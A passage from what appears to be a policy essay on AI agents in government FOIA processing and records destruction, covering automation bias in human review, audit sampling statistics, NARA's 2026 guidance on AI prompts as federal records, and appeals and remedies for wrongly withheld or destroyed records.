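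The proposed agent would have a conflict of interest that the paper doesn't discuss. It would help requesters word their requests, but it would also ask them to narrow those requests, which saves the agency work. A requester who doesn't know what records exist can't tell whether the advice to narrow is good. The agent would also guide the requester through an appeal against its own decision.

Baron and Wilczek write that judging whether a release would cause foreseeable harm may be "a bridge too far" for today's AI, though perhaps not for long. They expect that checking every request by hand will come to seem archaic, but they want people to always audit the process as a whole.

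Marshall, in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, would instead sort the tasks by risk, meaning how likely and how severe harm would be. His low-risk tasks include acknowledging a request, telling the requester when to expect an answer, sorting documents and removing duplicates. He thinks AI does these well and that mistakes in them don't matter much. He considers the decisions at the core of FOIA high-risk.

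The risk of a task depends on its details. Removing exact duplicates is safe, but removing near-duplicates may not be, because one copy of an email may include a supervisor's comment that the other lacks. If a program handles a million documents and removes one in 10,000 by mistake, it will hide 100 documents from everyone who works on the request later.

Erin Coyle of Arizona State University and Eric Robinson of the University of South Carolina wrote a paper on AI and FOIA law, which Robinson's college describes in an announcement, *AI and FOIA focus of CIC award-winning faculty research*. They want the AI to give a court what it needs to review the AI's work. An agency has to show that its search was reasonably calculated to find all the relevant records, so they would require the AI to log its search terms and every system it searched. The AI would also have to prepare a Vaughn index,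 which lists each withheld passage and the exemption that covers it. It would redact a copy and leave the original untouched, so that a judge could compare the two.

Agencies now usually prepare a Vaughn index only after a requester sues. An agent could produce one for every request, which would be an improvement, but the index could be very long. The health department's redaction software made 148,813 redactions in a single run, and reading an index with that many entries would take 413 hours at ten seconds each. Requesters would need a way to sort the entries by exemption and group similar ones.

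The three proposals are partly compatible. Marshall's sorting could determine which decisions need a person's approval, and that person could check Coyle and Robinson's logs, which Baron and Wilczek's audits would also need. The proposals differ mainly on whether an agency may withhold a passage that no person has looked at. One reason to allow it is that a requester can get a wrongful redaction reversed on appeal, but this protects only requesters who know enough to appeal. Until agencies measure how often their software withholds too much, they have little basis for removing the human reviewer.

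### Whether human approval catches mistakes

NARA (2025) requires its staff to review and validate everything its approved AI assistant produces. Many institutions have a similar rule. Such rules protect institutions only if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and gave them suggestions that they said came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 scans. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% and 20% correctly.

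Reviewers may also overlook what software fails to flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People who had a reliable but imperfect warning system missed more of the events it didn't flag than people who had no system. Someone checking an AI's suggested redactions is in a similar position, because the marked passages draw attention away from the rest of the page.

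Neither experiment involved records. A records agent might be wrong much less often than the fake mammography system, though that could make its reviewers even less alert. Suggestions can still help overall. In the Glasgow experiments on government records, reviewers made accurate decisions faster when they saw a classifier's predictions. An institution therefore has to measure how much human approval improves decisions in its own office.

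One way to estimate how many mistakes a records officer misses is to plant known ones. Testers could take 50 emails that the office must keep and add copies of them to a list of emails for destruction. If the officer spots 30 of the copies, the officer's catch rate is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. If the officer also correctly removes 120 real emails, the list probably had about 200 real mistakes at first, and about 80 remain. This estimate assumes that the planted emails are as hard to spot as the real mistakes.

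For part of the list, the office could also have officers decide what to do with each email before they see the agent's suggestion. Officers need enough time to read the emails and must be free to reject the whole list, because an officer whose manager expects 10,000 emails to be approved by Friday is likely to approve them all.

### What a clean sample proves

An auditor can check a random sample of the agent's decisions before the deletions become final, instead of approving every one. If a share e of the decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − e)^n. With e = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 decisions can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. If the agent is about to destroy a million records, up to about 10,000 of those destructions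 could still be wrong.

If an auditor checks n records and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. To bring that limit down to 100 wrongful destructions in a million records, the auditor would need to check 30,000 records and find no errors. The Cabinet Office estimates that one person can review 200,000 documents a year, so this would take one person about eight weeks. If the auditor finds one error in a sample of 300, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, or 16,000 records in a million.

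These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor tends to agree with the agent and misses half of the errors, a clean sample of 300 allows an error rate of about 2%, or 20,000 records wrongly destroyed.

A sample of the whole collection can also miss a serious error in a small part of it. Suppose the agent wrongly marks for destruction all 5,000 records of one class, out of the million in the collection. A sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. An auditor should therefore sample each important class separately.

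### When AI prompts and outputs are records

Auditors and courts can only examine what an agency keeps. On 21 August 2026, NARA issued guidance on when AI materials count as federal records. This depends on whether the agency relied on the material in a decision, used it for official business, shared it or put it into an agency system. Using AI doesn't create a record by itself. The table gives the main cases.

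| Material | Probably a record | Probably not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system and shared or used officially | Kept only for the employee's convenience |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Query results that nobody used |
| Audit trails | Captured by the agency and used, for example, in an investigation | Kept by one employee as a reminder |
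| Software | Written or significantly modified for the agency | An unmodified commercial product |

Where the material is stored also matters. If a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic merely retains what its chatbot wrote, NARA doesn't necessarily consider it received by the agency. NARA does consider it received if someone downloads the text or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it officially.

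AI records need an approved schedule like any others, and an existing one, GRS 5.2, covers many of them. It applies to transitory records, which an agency needs only briefly, and intermediary records, such as rough drafts. NARA lets agencies destroy an intermediary record once the final record exists or once they no longer need the intermediary one, whichever is later. However, NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) excludes from both categories anything an agency needs to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making." It also excludes early versions with comments that show how officials reached a decision, if the final version omits those comments.

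Suppose an agent recommends destroying the benefits emails and gives its reasons, and a records officer relies on those reasons to approve the deletion. The reasons are evidence of a decision, so the office should keep them as a record, not treat them as transitory. But if the officer reads them in a chatbot window, approves the deletion elsewhere and saves nothing, the office may have no record of why it destroyed the emails.

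In *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026), Ramzanali and Mullins criticize the guidance, arguing that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they don't create records of their AI use. Marcum (2026) noted on social media that the public appeared to have had no opportunity to comment on the policy. By contrast, NARA has to publish retention schedules for comment.

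The guidance does not permit agencies to hide decisions. NARA reminds them that they must document their decisions well enough for Congress to scrutinise them, and an output that officials relied on is probably a record. It also suggests that FOIA staff may need to keep the prompts they used to search for records, in case they have to defend the search in court. The weakness is that each agency has the main responsibility for deciding what is a record, and in practice individual employees will make most of those decisions. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) cites an official's figure of over 3.4 million AI users across government in May, and few of them are likely to think about records law when they close a chat.

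Qflow's *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)* (2026) proposes building the choice into the work, for example by adding a field to every decision memo for which AI system the author used and what the reviewer changed. Qflow sells records software, so it has an interest in this solution, but it is a good one because it doesn't depend on employees recognising a record or require the agency to keep every idle question to a chatbot. Qflow also points out that the existing schedules don't cover data kept only to train AI, so agencies can't destroy such data until NARA approves a schedule for it.

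Fixed retention periods can cause problems too. According to an update in the Department of Energy's *GRS FAQ 5.2* (2023), the department changed its rule for intermediary records in August. Staff now destroy electronic ones after 180 days instead of waiting for the final record. The rule is simple, and software could apply it reliably. But if an AI compared bids for a contract in January and officials chose the winner in September, the comparison would be destroyed in July unless somebody had recognised it as evidence of the decision.

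Other archives put more emphasis on documentation. Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, agencies must document how they create AI content wherever possible, especially when they rely on it for decisions. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* says that AI material officials use to develop policy "most certainly would not" be transitory.

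Material that isn't a record may still become public. NARA warns that even copies kept for reference can be subject to FOIA requests or to discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's evidence. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which one side wanted to use an AI investigation as evidence. The court ordered that side to hand over all the prompts and outputs, including those from failed attempts. If judges applied the same reasoning to FOIA, an agency that defended its search by citing one successful prompt would also have to reveal the prompts that found nothing.

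Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the Trump administration, requested agencies' AI inputs and outputs and has already received records confirming that the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI in repealing guidance documents. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are now pressing for records of the president's own chatbot use. Those records would fall under the Presidential Records Act, a different law from the one NARA's guidance explains.

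### Appeal and remedy

A requester who thinks an agency has withheld too much can appeal within the agency, ask OGIS to mediate, and finally sue. The judge is supposed to decide the matter afresh, without deferring to the agency. Kwoka (2024) argues that in practice courts have given requesters no meaningful recourse, so agencies have little incentive to obey the law fully. She proposes an independent information commission to enforce it. In its *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), the FOIA Advisory Committee instead asks Congress to create a specialised FOIA court, reaffirm that judges must decide afresh, and spell out what they can order agencies to do.

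A commission would probably be better than a court at finding faults in an agent. A judge normally sees one requester's dispute, while a commission could examine the agent's instructions and test it on many requests. A specialised court would still be useful when an agency refused to cooperate.

Appeals against an agent's decision also need a reviewer who can reach a different answer. If the agency runs the same model with the same instructions again, it will probably get the same result. A person should read the original record and decide before seeing the agent's reasons. If the requester wins, the agency should check whether the agent made the same mistake elsewhere. Suppose a faulty instruction led the agent to mask job titles in 1,000 requests, and ten of those requesters appealed. Traditional appeals would help only those ten. But the agency could correct the instruction and rerun all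 1,000 requests, which would be far cheaper with an agent than with human reviewers.

None of this works for a record that no longer exists. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that FOIA doesn't require agencies to retrieve documents that left their possession before anyone requested them. If a claimant asks for the deleted benefits emails, the office may reply that it found no records, and the claimant would have no reason to suspect that an agent had destroyed them.

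An institution can still reduce the harm by looking for copies in other people's mailboxes, telling those affected what it lost, and no longer holding the missing evidence against them. The benefits office could reconsider the claim and assume that the missing emails would have helped the claimant. After the landing cards scandal, the British government set up a compensation scheme for people who had suffered because they couldn't prove their right to live in the country. Compensation can make up for a lost job or home, but it can't recover the information on the cards for historians.

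People therefore need a chance to object before an agent destroys anything, as the historians had with the immigration schedule. An office that uses an agent could publish a description of each class of records it plans to destroy, say how it tested the agent, and wait for objections. A judge who agreed with an objector could then order the office to keep the records.
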